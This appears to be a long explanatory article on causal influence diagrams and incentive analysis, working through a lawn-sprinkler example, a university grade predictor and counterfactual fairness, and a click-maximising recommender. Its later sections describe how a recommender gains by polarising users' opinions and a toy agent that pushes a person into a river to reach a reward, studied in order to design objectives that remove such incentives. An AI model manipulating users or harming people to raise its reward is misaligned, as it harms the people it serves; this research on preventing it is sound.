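# Predicting what an agent would do with new actions or information, using causal models of its incentives

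## How a causal diagram represents an agent and its options

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision. One node represents the agent's choice, others represent the features of the world that bear on it, and at least one represents what the agent is trying to obtain. Arrows run from causes to effects. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Decision analysts invented influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have used the causal version to predict how a system trained on some objective will behave, which is called incentive analysis. Much of this work concerns hypothetical situations in which the agent can observe or affect something it currently can't. Anyone about to give a program a new data source or tool would like to know how the program will use it before there is any behaviour to observe.

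### A lawn, a forecast and a sprinkler

Everitt, Fox and colleagues in the Causal Incentives Working Group use the example of a Mr Jones, who decides in the morning whether to water his lawn with a sprinkler. By then he has heard the weather forecast and knows whether the newspaper has arrived. The diagram of his problem has five nodes: weather, forecast, newspaper, sprinkler and grass. The weather has an arrow to the forecast, which tracks the coming weather, and another to the grass. The sprinkler also has an arrow to the grass, and the forecast and the newspaper each have an arrow to the sprinkler.

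The sprinkler is a decision node, so the agent chooses its value. The grass is a utility node, so its value is a number that the agent wants to be high. Weather, forecast and newspaper are chance nodes, whose values the environment determines. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it marks something the agent knows when it chooses. No link runs from the weather to the sprinkler, so Mr Jones has to decide based on the forecast alone.

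The diagram depicts a structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The model consists of the variables of interest, a background variable for each of them, a probability distribution over the background variables, and a function for each variable of interest. The function determines the variable's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its background variable. All the randomness comes from the background variables. For instance, the forecast is a function of the weather and the forecasters' luck that day.

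An intervention replaces one of these functions and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with a constant, so that X takes the value x whatever the values of its parents. A soft intervention replaces it with another function of the same parents. The arrows need a causal reading because intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Hearing a forecast of rain gives Mr Jones evidence that it will rain, but a prankster who makes the radio announcer read out "rain" does not change the weather.

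A decision node has no function until the agent supplies one. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a policy as exactly this missing function: a rule that takes what the agent observes, plus a random element if the agent wants to randomise, and returns an action. Once a policy fills the gap, the diagram and its numbers form an ordinary structural causal model, and one can compute the probability of anything in it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, write the value of a policy π as

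V(π) = E[ U₁ + … + Uₙ | π ]

where the U's are the utility nodes and E is the average over chance. An optimal policy is any π that makes V(π) as large as it can be. There may be several.

Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, and the forecast is right four days in five. On a sunny day, a watered lawn scores 10 and a dry one 0. On a rainy day, an unwatered lawn scores 9 and a watered one scores 6, because it gets too wet. Without the forecast, Mr Jones does best to water every day, for an average score of 8. With the forecast, he does best to water only when it predicts sun, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.2. The difference, 0.2, is the forecast's value of information. The newspaper's value of information is zero, because it has no bearing on the weather or the grass.

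### Four ways to expand an option set

An agent's option set expands when it gains a new observation, action or influence. A diagram can represent this in four ways, which differ in how much the modeller must find out before making any prediction.

The easiest change is to add an information link, for example one that lets Mr Jones see the coming weather itself. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the modeller can then keep every probability as it was, because the model never assigned any to the decision. The one restriction is that the new observation cannot lie downstream of the decision. Mr Jones cannot see this evening's grass before he waters it this morning, and an arrow from the evening grass to his decision would make a loop, which the diagrams do not allow.

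One can also add an action to the decision's domain, the set of actions open to the agent. Suppose the sprinkler gains a half setting, and the grass scores 9.5 after half watering in either weather. That score is a new fact about the world, needed because the old model didn't specify what half watering does.

A more drastic change is to add an arrow from the decision to a variable that it could not previously affect. Suppose the control panel gains a button that seeds the clouds and always brings rain. An arrow from the decision to the weather would again make a loop, because the weather affects the forecast and the forecast informs the decision. The modeller has to split the weather into two variables, the weather that was on its way, which the forecast tracks, and the weather that arrives, which the button can change. Shachter and Heckerman give a medical example in their 2010 chapter *Pearl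 Causality and the Value of Control*, where no decision can affect a patient's genotype until the model includes gene therapy as an option. They also warn that a system upgrade meant to fix bugs may introduce new ones, so an action aimed at one variable needs arrows to others as well.

Finally, the agent can choose a variable's function outright, which is the expansion behind value of control. In the 2021 definition of Everitt and colleagues, a variable X has positive value of control if the agent can do better by choosing a policy together with a new function for X, using the same parents, than it can with the best policy alone. Shachter and Heckerman distinguish this from "value of do", which is what the agent gains by setting the variable to a fixed value. Fixing the forecast at "sun" makes it useless and leaves Mr Jones 0.2 worse off, whereas choosing how it depends on the weather lets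 him make it perfect.

| What Mr Jones can see or do | Best policy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on or off, no forecast | Water every day | 8.0 |
| The same, with the forecast | Water if the forecast is sun | 8.2 |
| Also sees the coming weather | Water if it will be sunny | 9.5 |
| Forecast and a half setting | Half setting every day | 9.5 |
| Forecast and a cloud-seeding button | Water if the forecast is sun, seed if it is rain | 9.1 |
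| Chooses the forecast's function | Make it always right, then follow it | 9.5 |
| Chooses the weather's function | Sun every day, water every day | 10.0 |

With the half setting available, Mr Jones uses neither of his old settings and ignores the forecast, whose value has dropped from 0.2 to zero, but the graph is unchanged. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues separate the graph, which consists of nodes and arrows, from the model, which adds a domain and probabilities. The new action alters only the model. Graphical tests use only the arrows to determine whether an observation could be useful or a variable worth controlling, so their results stay the same when a new action opens no new path. The graph still admits value of information for the forecast, meaning that the forecast would have value under some choice of numbers, though it has none under these. Predicting how the half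 setting changes Mr Jones's behaviour requires a calculation with the numbers. The cloud-seeding button, however, creates a path from the decision through the weather to the grass, which a graphical test can detect.

### Changes the agent knows about and changes it does not

The prankster now makes the radio announce the opposite of the true forecast every day. The effect of this intervention on the forecast depends on whether Mr Jones knows about it. If he doesn't, he keeps his old policy and averages 4.3. If he finds out, he reverses the policy, watering when the radio announces rain, and averages 8.2 again.

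Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) formalized this distinction in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A pre-policy change happens before the agent selects its policy, and the agent knows about it. A post-policy change happens afterward, and the agent keeps its policy even if that policy no longer makes sense. To compute the effect of a pre-policy change, one alters the problem and then solves for the agent's policy. For a post-policy change, one solves for the policy first. "Before" and "after" refer to what the agent knows when it chooses its policy, and have little to do with the order in which events occur.

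The worked example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and can go to university. Going lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy, and getting a job raises it by 5. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker, but the only information its automated hiring system has is whether the applicant has a degree. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the system hires only graduates. If a lottery instead sends half of all workers to university at random and the firm knows this, a degree does not indicate whether a worker is hard-working, the best policy is to hire everybody, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. If the lottery is secret, the system keeps rejecting everyone without a degree, and the worker's expected payoff is 1.75.

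For an agent that learns by repetition, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests treating a change as pre-policy if it holds in every round, so that the agent can learn about it, and as post-policy if it affects one round after learning has finished. When there are several agents, some may know of a change while others do not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework so that each agent can respond only to the changes it can see.

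A prediction about new options must be a prediction about a pre-policy change, one to which the agent can adapt its policy. If Mr Jones's policy stayed fixed, a new information link would have no effect, because his old rule doesn't use the new fact. He wouldn't use the half setting either, for the same reason. The value of an observation or of control is the difference between two optima, so it assumes that the agent finds the new optimum. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the lawn example, comparing the world with the forecast to the world without it makes sense only if Mr Jones adapts to each. Response incentives are the exception among the standard concepts, because they hold the policy fixed and concern what the chosen rule reacts to. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would change the decision after some change in that variable.

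### From advice to prediction

Most of these tools are older than their use on AI. The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined value of information in 1966, and in *Proximal Decision Analysis* (1971) he valued two imaginary powers: clairvoyance, which reveals an uncertain variable, and wizardry, which turns it into a decision. In a causal diagram, clairvoyance corresponds to adding an information link and wizardry to taking control of a variable. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006) dates the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, when analysts wanted to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. There were too many scenarios for a decision tree, which needs a branch for every combination of events. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson,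 2005) credits the new diagram with showing the order of decisions and the flow of information in a single picture. Ross Shachter introduced value of control to the influence-diagram literature in 1986. Analysts long calculated it separately from value of information, until *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (2005) treated both as interventions that modify the structure of the original problem.

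These diagrams were used to advise a human decision-maker. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues put a machine learning system in the decision node instead. In its running example, the system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness but observes only the user's step count. The paper analyses which other facts the system would have an incentive to observe. In 2021 the same group wrote "we invert the perspective", meaning that they would use the diagrams to predict how trained systems behave.

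Using a causal diagram to predict an agent's choices is harder than using one to give advice. An analyst can ask a client what she believes and wants, and the advice is still good even if she then chooses badly. A forecaster cannot rely on a neural network's answers to these questions, and a bad choice by the system makes the prediction wrong. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) says that incentive analysis predicts behaviour "imperfectly" and assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals.

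### What a prediction about new options assumes

Five assumptions have to hold, and "smart enough" covers only some of them. The lawn example shows how each can fail.

The graph must be right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the causal relationships have to be known, but found it somewhat reassuring that many of them follow from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. Kenton and colleagues are less reassured, because the modeller often just assumes the graph without much justification. Experts can also get a graph badly wrong. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, recounts that the accepted model of contract bidding, published in 1956, contained a mistaken independence assumption, which implied that a bidder who knows its own bid learns nothing about the contract's worth from its rivals' bids. Nobody caught the mistake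 until 1971, after it had cost oil companies many millions of dollars in leases on the Gulf Coast.

The utility node must represent what the agent actually pursues. If Mr Jones cares more about his water bill than about his grass, he will leave the sprinkler off. A diagram whose utility node represents only the state of his grass will predict that he turns it on, even if the rest of the diagram is correct.

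The modeller must also know the agent's beliefs, because the agent optimises against the world as it believes it to be. The standard calculation assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. With the numbers above, following the forecast beats watering every day only if the forecast is right more than about 77 per cent of the time. The forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, but if Mr Jones believes it is right only 75 per cent of the time, he will rationally ignore it. An agent's beliefs about a new option are especially doubtful, because it has had no chance to try it.

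The agent must also choose at or near the optimum. Hammond and colleagues allow for agents that settle for any policy within ε of the best. If ε is 0.2, Mr Jones may water every day and ignore the forecast, because that policy scores 8.0 and the best scores 8.2. A small incentive therefore supports only a weak prediction, and the graph alone doesn't show whether an incentive is small or large.

The last assumption is that something will revise the policy after the option set expands. Kenton and colleagues observe that most policies learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, are frozen once training ends and will not adjust if their actions begin to have different effects. The training process would adjust, so for such a program the prediction describes the policy that training would produce if the new option were there from the start. The copy already in use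 may go on as before until someone retrains it.

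## A grade predictor given one more fact about each student

A university trains a program on the records of past students to predict applicants' grades, and uses the predictions to decide whom to admit. If the university adds a column to the records, it will train the program again, so the policy can adapt to the new fact. Everitt and colleagues used this as a running example in 2021. At their hypothetical university, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The program sees each applicant's school and gender but not their race, and it scores well when its prediction matches the grade. The diagram has these arrows:

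- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision node and accuracy is the utility node.

### Which facts could improve the prediction

A new fact is useful only if it carries information about the score that the program doesn't already have. One can check for this with d-separation, a test that goes back to Verma and Pearl in 1988. Pick two variables, and a set of other variables whose values are known. Then look at every path between the two, ignoring which way the arrows point. A path is closed, meaning that it carries no information, if at least one of these things happens along it:

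- It passes through a known variable in a chain, A → B → C. Once one knows the school, race gives no further information about education.
- It passes through a known common cause, A ← B → C. If race affects both a student's postcode and their school, the postcode is no guide to the school once one knows the race.
- Two arrows meet at a variable, A → B ← C, and neither that variable (a "collider") nor anything downstream of it is known.

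If every path is closed, the two variables are independent given the known ones, whatever the numbers in the model.

The collider rule is the least intuitive, because here knowing a variable's value opens a path, so one new input can make another useful. Suppose the university also sees an entrance test score, which depends on the student's education and on paid coaching, and suppose coaching has no effect on university grades. Knowing that an applicant had coaching doesn't help predict grades on its own, but it does help once the university has the test score, because a coached applicant probably had a weaker education than an uncoached one with the same score.

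An observation is requisite if an open path connects it to a utility node downstream of the decision when the decision and all the other observations are known. The school is requisite, because nothing closes the path from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender has two paths to accuracy. The first goes through the predicted grade and is closed because the predicted grade is known. The second goes to the predicted grade, then backwards along the arrow from the school, and through education to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path, but knowing the school closes it. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph, which here is the same diagram without the arrow from gender.

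To assess a fact that the program can't yet see, we add an information link from that fact to the prediction and repeat the test. The graph admits value of information for the fact exactly when the fact is requisite in the enlarged graph. When the program can see the student's school, race fails the test because its only route to the grade passes through the school. If the university hides the school from the program, that route opens and the graph admits value of information for race.

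### Where the graph stops and the numbers begin

Everitt and colleagues proved that this criterion is sound and complete for a single decision. Soundness means that no choice of numbers can produce value of information when the criterion rules it out. Completeness means that if the criterion doesn't rule it out, at least one choice of numbers produces it, so no test that uses only the arrows can do better.

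The soundness proof alters an optimal policy to treat every applicant as if the record gave the same gender. Gender has no bearing on the score once the school and the prediction are known, so the altered policy scores just as well. The completeness proof constructs a set of numbers for which seeing the fact raises the agent's score. In the simplest case, the fact is a coin toss whose result passes along the open path to the utility node, and the agent scores 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the fact can always score 1, while one that doesn't averages 0.5.

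Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999. According to Everitt and colleagues, it failed because it showed only that the utility depends statistically on the observation, which doesn't mean that an agent can do better by seeing the observation. A numerical example shows the difference.

Suppose half the students attend a good school. Students from good schools get high grades with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.4, and a correct prediction scores 1. Without any useful information about each student, the program does best to predict high grades for everyone, and is right 60 per cent of the time. If it is given each student's school, it predicts high grades for students from good schools and low grades for the rest, and is right 70 per cent of the time. Now suppose it is given each student's race instead, and there are two racial groups of equal size. If 70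 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other attend good schools, the probabilities of a high grade are 0.68 and 0.52. Both are above one half, so the program still predicts high grades for everyone and gains nothing. If the rates are 90 and 10 per cent, the probabilities are 0.76 and 0.44, and the program does better by predicting low grades for the second group.

| What the program sees | Share of each group at good schools | Best policy | Accuracy | Does race affect the prediction? |
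|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither school nor race | Either pair of rates | High for everyone | 0.60 | No |
| School | Either pair of rates | High if the school is good | 0.70 | Yes, through the school |
| School and race | Either pair of rates | High if the school is good | 0.70 | Yes, through the school |
| Race | 0.7 and 0.3 | High for everyone | 0.60 | No |
| Race | 0.9 and 0.1 | High for the first group only | 0.66 | Yes |

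The last two rows have the same graph, which admits value of information for race, so only the numbers determine whether race is valuable. If the two rates add up to 1, race becomes valuable when the lower one falls below 0.25.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. He suggests adapting the argument that variables joined by an open path are dependent in almost all models. But "almost all" would be too strong for value of information. In the example, race is informative about grades at every rate except 0.5, yet it is worthless at any rate between 0.25 and 0.5, and this stays true under small changes to the other numbers.

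Whether knowing race helps also depends on the scoring rule. If the program had to report a probability and were penalized by squared error, knowing race would help even at rates of 0.7 and 0.3, cutting the average loss from 0.24 to about 0.234.

In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) bound how much information can be worth without fixing what the agent is trying to achieve. They take the sequence of events, the probabilities and the agent's information as given, and find the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the agent's expected payoff, over all payoffs that are never negative. The factor is 2 for a buyer who can't distinguish a good car from a bad one when the two are equally likely. Likewise, seeing the hidden school could at most double the program's score, whatever the university rewarded, and with accuracy as the score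 it adds one sixth. Such a bound is useful when the goal is uncertain, but it can be hard to compute. They prove that the problem is NP-complete even for perfect information and a single decision-maker with perfect memory.

### When the best predictor is unfair

A fact can have value of information even if the agent has no way to learn it. Carey and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair would still gain from knowing the altitude. They introduced response incentives to identify the variables that influence an optimal agent's decision, including those it never observes directly.

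A graph admits a response incentive on a variable exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to the decision. This means that a change in the variable must be able to reach the agent through an observation worth using. Race meets the condition because it affects the school, and the school is requisite. Gender does not meet it, because the minimal reduction removes the arrow that runs from gender directly into the decision.

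This matters for counterfactual fairness, a definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if changing the attribute, and letting the change work its way through the model, would leave the decision as it was. In symbols,

Pr(D_a′ = d | o, a) = Pr(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and every observation o that can occur together with a. D is the actual decision, and D_a′ is the decision the policy would have made if the attribute had been a′.

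Suppose again that 0.9 of the first group and 0.1 of the second attend a good school, and that the program is given each student's school but not their race. Suppose also that any student in the second group who attends a good school would have attended one as a member of the first. Then out of every ten students in the second group, nine attend a weaker school, and eight of those nine would have attended a good one had their race been different. The program predicts low grades for all nine, but would have predicted high grades for the eight had their race been different. It is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though it is not given anyone's race.

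Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. For unfairness to be merely possible, the original graph needs only a directed path from the attribute to the decision. A badly trained program at this university could treat men and women differently, but doing so would not improve its predictions. Every program that predicts as well as possible is unfair with respect to race.

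Everitt and colleagues propose removing the school from the predictor's inputs. No path then leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. In the example, this lowers the predictor's accuracy by ten percentage points. A university that considers schooling a legitimate ground for admission may also reject the definition of unfairness, since it counts any influence of race on the prediction as unfair, even influence through the school a student attended.

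Once the school is hidden, the graph admits value of information for race. Everitt and colleagues write that unfair behaviour will result if the program then gains access to race. By the figures above, that is true at rates of 0.9 and 0.1 but false at 0.7 and 0.3. The program could also gain access indirectly, for example through a postcode that depends on race and has no effect of its own on grades. The postcode is nonrequisite while the school is visible. Hiding the school makes the postcode requisite, because it is evidence about race and so about the school, and the graph again admits a response incentive on race. Anyone who deletes an input should therefore run the test again on those that remain. The test won't settle every question about proxies. In a later post, Everitt and colleagues say it is an open problem when a system has an incentive to use one variable as a stand-in for another.

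### Several decisions

Many systems make more than one decision, and a later decision can make an earlier observation pointless. Suppose one program reads each applicant's school and writes a note, and the grade predictor then reads both the note and the school. On a first pass, the school looks requisite for the note-writer. But the note is nonrequisite for the predictor because the predictor already has the school. Deleting the link from the note to the predictor removes the note-writer's influence on accuracy, so the note-writer's observation of the school becomes nonrequisite too.

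With several decisions, one therefore has to keep deleting nonrequisite links until none are left. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that this procedure is sound and that the order of deletion doesn't matter. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) that it is also complete for observations of chance nodes, which was the first such result for more than one decision.

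The proof has to ensure that a later decision can't substitute for the earlier one. It therefore requires the agent, at the later decision, to report one bit of a hidden string correctly. The earlier decision determines which bit the agent sees then. The position of the reported bit reveals what the earlier decision was, so the utility can depend on whether that decision matched what the agent observed when making it.

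The result applies only to soluble graphs, where you can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the agent followed at earlier ones. If an agent remembers everything it has seen and done, its graph is always soluble. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past choices, for which the test can give a false positive. If the best policy fixes the first choice in advance, the agent doesn't need to look it up later.

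Memory of a past choice can be valuable when the graph is not soluble. If the grade predictor can't observe the school and has only the note, the best way to read the note depends on the code the note-writer used. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, analyse a graph of this shape. The agent observes a coin toss before its first decision and observes only that decision before its second. The reward is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. Observing the first decision raises the agent's best average reward from 0.5 to 1. Lee and Bareinboim published a criterion in 2020 that covers insoluble graphs, but it is not known to be complete. Carey, Lee and Evans proved that one of its conditions is necessary and left the others open.

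Carey's thesis gives a cautious rule for response incentives, which is to treat every decision but one as a chance node and apply the single-decision test. If the test rules out the incentive, no policy at the other decisions can create it.

### Other agents who know what the agent can see

A single decision-maker who finds the best policy can't do worse with more information, because it can always ignore the extra information. A related theorem of Blackwell's shows that adding noise to such an agent's observations never raises the best score it can expect. Both guarantees can fail when there is a second agent.

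*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two firms that make the same product. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm (the follower) instead sees the other's output before choosing its own, the other firm (the leader) makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower's best reply is to make 3 units and earn 9. Gaining the observation reduces the follower's profit by 7. The follower would like to commit to ignoring what it sees, but once the leader has made 6 units, making 3 is its best move.

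The loss arises because the leader knows about the follower's new information and changes its own policy. A leader who didn't know would still make 4 units, and the follower would still earn 16. Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that in almost every game, some small change would give a player more information and lower its expected utility, unless one restricts which changes are allowed. Something similar may happen to the university if applicants learn that their school counts. Some families will move to be near a good school, and the link between school and grades in the old records may no longer hold.

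### What trained predictors do with an extra input

Everything so far concerns optimal policies, but a trained predictor's policy may not be optimal. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) ran an experiment close to the hypothetical one. They used the records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large US public university to predict who would drop out within a year. They trained each model with and without four attributes: gender, underrepresented minority status, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. All the models also used the students' earlier results, enrolment details and first-term grades.

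The extra inputs made no significant difference to performance. In tests on the students who entered in autumn 2018, the better of the two types of model was 83.9 per cent accurate for residential students with or without the extra inputs. For online students, adding them raised its accuracy from 75.6 to 75.8 per cent. Yu and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that the attributes have little to do with dropping out, and they were very weak predictors even on their own. This resembles the case of race at rates of 0.7 and 0.3, where the groups differ too little to change the best prediction. The second was that the remaining inputs already encode the attributes, which was plausible only for gender.

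The predictors still used the new inputs. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, adding the attributes moved women up the ranking of dropout risk by about 50 places on average and men down by 88. Students without high financial need rose by about 105 places, and those with high need fell by 60. Incentive analysis allows for this. An observation is nonrequisite if some optimal policy ignores it, but training on a finite set of records may well produce a policy that uses it. Yu and colleagues favoured including the attributes, because the shifts tended to lower the predicted risk of groups that drop out more often.

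*Predicting students' performance in online courses using multiple data sources* (2021) measured how heavily its models relied on each input. In the models that combined academic and demographic features, the academic ones accounted for 99 per cent of the importance in one dataset and 100 per cent in another. We would expect this if a student's academic record already contains nearly all the useful information that demographic facts could add.

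Neither study started from a known causal graph, so their results are compatible with the criteria but don't test them. To test the criteria directly, one could generate student records from a known causal graph, add one column at a time, retrain the predictor after each addition, and check which columns it responds to. Without such evidence, the lack of an incentive to use gender is a poor reason to keep it as an input, because a trained predictor may respond to it anyway.

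## A content recommender that can change its users' opinions

The grade predictor could gain facts about students, but its predictions changed nothing about them. A recommender system, the program that picks posts for a social media feed, can change the people whose clicks it predicts. Everitt and colleagues modelled one whose designers reward it for clicks. They want it to match posts to each user's interests, but they don't want it to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The diagram has these arrows:

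- original opinions → model of opinions → posts → clicks
- original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions

The posts are the decision node and the clicks are the utility node. The program observes only the model of opinions, which is its estimate of what the user thinks.

### Control the agent lacks and control it has

Value of control is what an agent would gain from choosing a variable's function along with its policy. Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph admits value of control for a variable exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to a utility node. In the university example, gender could affect accuracy only through the arrow from gender to the predicted grade. The minimal reduction lacks that arrow, so the predictor would gain nothing from controlling applicants' gender.

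For the recommender, the minimal reduction deletes nothing, and every variable other than the decision passes the test for value of control. This includes the original opinions, because a click-maximiser would do better if its users arrived with opinions that were easy to cater to. But no post can change those original opinions, so their value of control has no effect on what the recommender does now. It matters when the recommender gains new options. Suppose the company also lets the program choose the advertisements that attract new users. The program then has an earlier decision with an arrow to the original opinions, and the best policy may be to advertise to people whose clicks are easy to get.

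An instrumental control incentive concerns only variables that the agent can already affect. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is a hypothetical inside another hypothetical. Let X be the user's influenced opinion, and let X_d be the opinion the user would have had after seeing post d. Then U_{X_d} is the number of clicks that would follow if the program showed the post it actually chose, but the user's opinion were X_d. Post d affects this number only by way of the opinion. The incentive is present, given an observation o, if for every optimal policy some post d makes

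E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

The graph admits the incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If the decision can't affect X, then X_d is the same for every d. If X can't affect the utility, the value of X_d makes no difference. In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path. If the posts also made users lose sleep, and sleep had no effect on clicks, there would be no incentive on sleep, however much they lost.

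### Two rounds of posts

Suppose the recommender shows each user two posts, one after the other. Neutral posts get 0.5 clicks each on average. A polarising first post gets 0.4, but it changes the user's opinions, and the second post then gets 0.8. A recommender that maximises clicks will show the polarising post first, because the two posts then get 1.2 clicks in total, compared with 1.0 for two neutral posts.

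To check for a control incentive, we keep the polarising post but give the user the opinions that a neutral post would have left them with. The total falls to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the incentive is present. To find the value of control, we let the program set the user's opinions directly. It would polarise the user and still show a neutral first post, for a total of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which is 0.1 more than it can get through its posts alone. If its posts had no effect on opinions, it would get 1.0, so the value of control would be 0.3. A recommender whose posts can polarise people gains 0.2 of this through them, but misses the other 0.1 because the polarising first post is less popular.

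An instrumental control incentive doesn't imply that the agent will manipulate anyone. If polarised users gave the second post only 0.55 clicks, the best policy would be to show two neutral posts, which would get 1.0 clicks in total. Polarising the user would get 0.95, because it would lose 0.1 clicks on the first post and gain only 0.05 on the second. The incentive would still be present by the definition, because a neutral first post followed by a polarised user would get 1.05. With these numbers, polarising the user increases the total only if the second post then gets more than 0.6 clicks.

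### The same statistics with different incentives

Suppose the company's logs show that users who saw a polarising first post have more extreme opinions and click more on the second post. In the diagram above, the opinions cause the extra clicks. But perhaps the polarising post ends on a cliffhanger, and users click on the next one to find out what happened. Then the post affects opinions and clicks separately, with no arrow from opinions to clicks. If the post completely determines the opinion, the two diagrams give identical statistics under every possible recommender policy.

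Everitt and colleagues make this point in an appendix with a pair of abstract diagrams. The middle variable has value of control and a control incentive only in the diagram with the extra arrow. Decision analysts had used a weaker standard, under which both diagrams count as causal because both correctly show what the decision affects. Another pair differs only in the direction of one arrow, which changes whether a variable can have a response incentive or value of control.

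The company can't find out which diagram is right by showing different posts to randomly chosen users, since both diagrams predict the same result. It would have to change opinions by some other means, or find users whose opinions had hardened for unrelated reasons. With its present options, the recommender polarises people whichever diagram is right. But once it gains a second way to change opinions, such as a chat feature, its behaviour depends on what causes clicks. It has a reason to use the chat to polarise people if opinions cause clicks, but not if the cliffhanger does.

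### Scoring that leaves out the path through opinions

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the control incentive by changing the score. A separately trained model of the user's original preferences predicts how many clicks each post would get, and the recommender is scored on those predictions instead of the real clicks. In the two-round example, showing a polarising post first now scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, because the user's original preferences would have led to only 0.5 clicks on the second post. Two neutral posts score 1.0, so the recommender shows those. It still has an incentive to find posts that the user likes.

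This works only if the model predicts the clicks of the original user. A model that learned from people who had already seen polarising posts might include the effect of those posts in its predictions. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting the clicks that each post would get if the user saw it on its own. The logs of a working recommender may contain little evidence about those clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a system that underestimates a user's interest in a category rarely shows that category, and so collects little data that could correct the mistake.

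Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised this redesign. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its users should have. A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate variable. The designer picks a default action and works out how the delicate variable Z would develop after it. Every candidate action a then receives the score it would earn if Z had developed that way:

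score(a) = E[U_{a, Z_default}]

With a neutral post as the default, this gives the same 0.9 and 1.0 as before. With a polarising post as the default, the scores are 1.2 for polarising and 1.3 for neutral, so the neutral post still scores higher. The default does not change the choice here because a polarised user clicks more on the second post whatever the first one was. It could change the choice if polarised users also preferred different posts.

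To use such an objective, the designer must know which variables are delicate, which variables affect which others, and how the delicate ones would develop under the default. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't show how they would develop, because an early effect of the action may feed both the paths the designer wants to count and those to leave out, and no experiment on the real system can separate these paths without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the system under a trusted policy, predicting a delicate variable's natural drift from its past, or, most crudely, freezing it at its current value.

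An agent with a path-specific objective can still respond to changes in the delicate variable. In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The short path earns a reward of 10, and the long path earns 1. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long path, unless the person has fallen into the river by accident, in which case it takes the short one. A recommender with such an objective could similarly adapt to a user whose views had changed for reasons other than its recommendations.

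The method guarantees only that the agent has no incentive to control the delicate variable, so the agent may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition, stability, which means that actions not aimed at the variable are unlikely to harm it. In their example of a violation, the posts that a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits changes in preferences whatever their cause. It caps how far a user's expected preferences under the recommender may diverge from those under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. Such a cap would cover side effects, but the designer again has to choose a baseline and estimate what would happen under it.

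A designer can also remove the causal paths that run through later states. *MONA* (2025) uses the criterion of Everitt and colleagues to analyse an agent that optimises only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of its current action. This agent has a control incentive on the state that its action immediately produces, but not on any later states or rewards. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on all of them. In the two-round example, a recommender scored only on the first post's clicks would choose the neutral post, which scores 0.5, over the alternative, which scores 0.4. Since the agent's own objective doesn't include later consequences, the overseer has to consider them when approving actions.

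### What the agent intends

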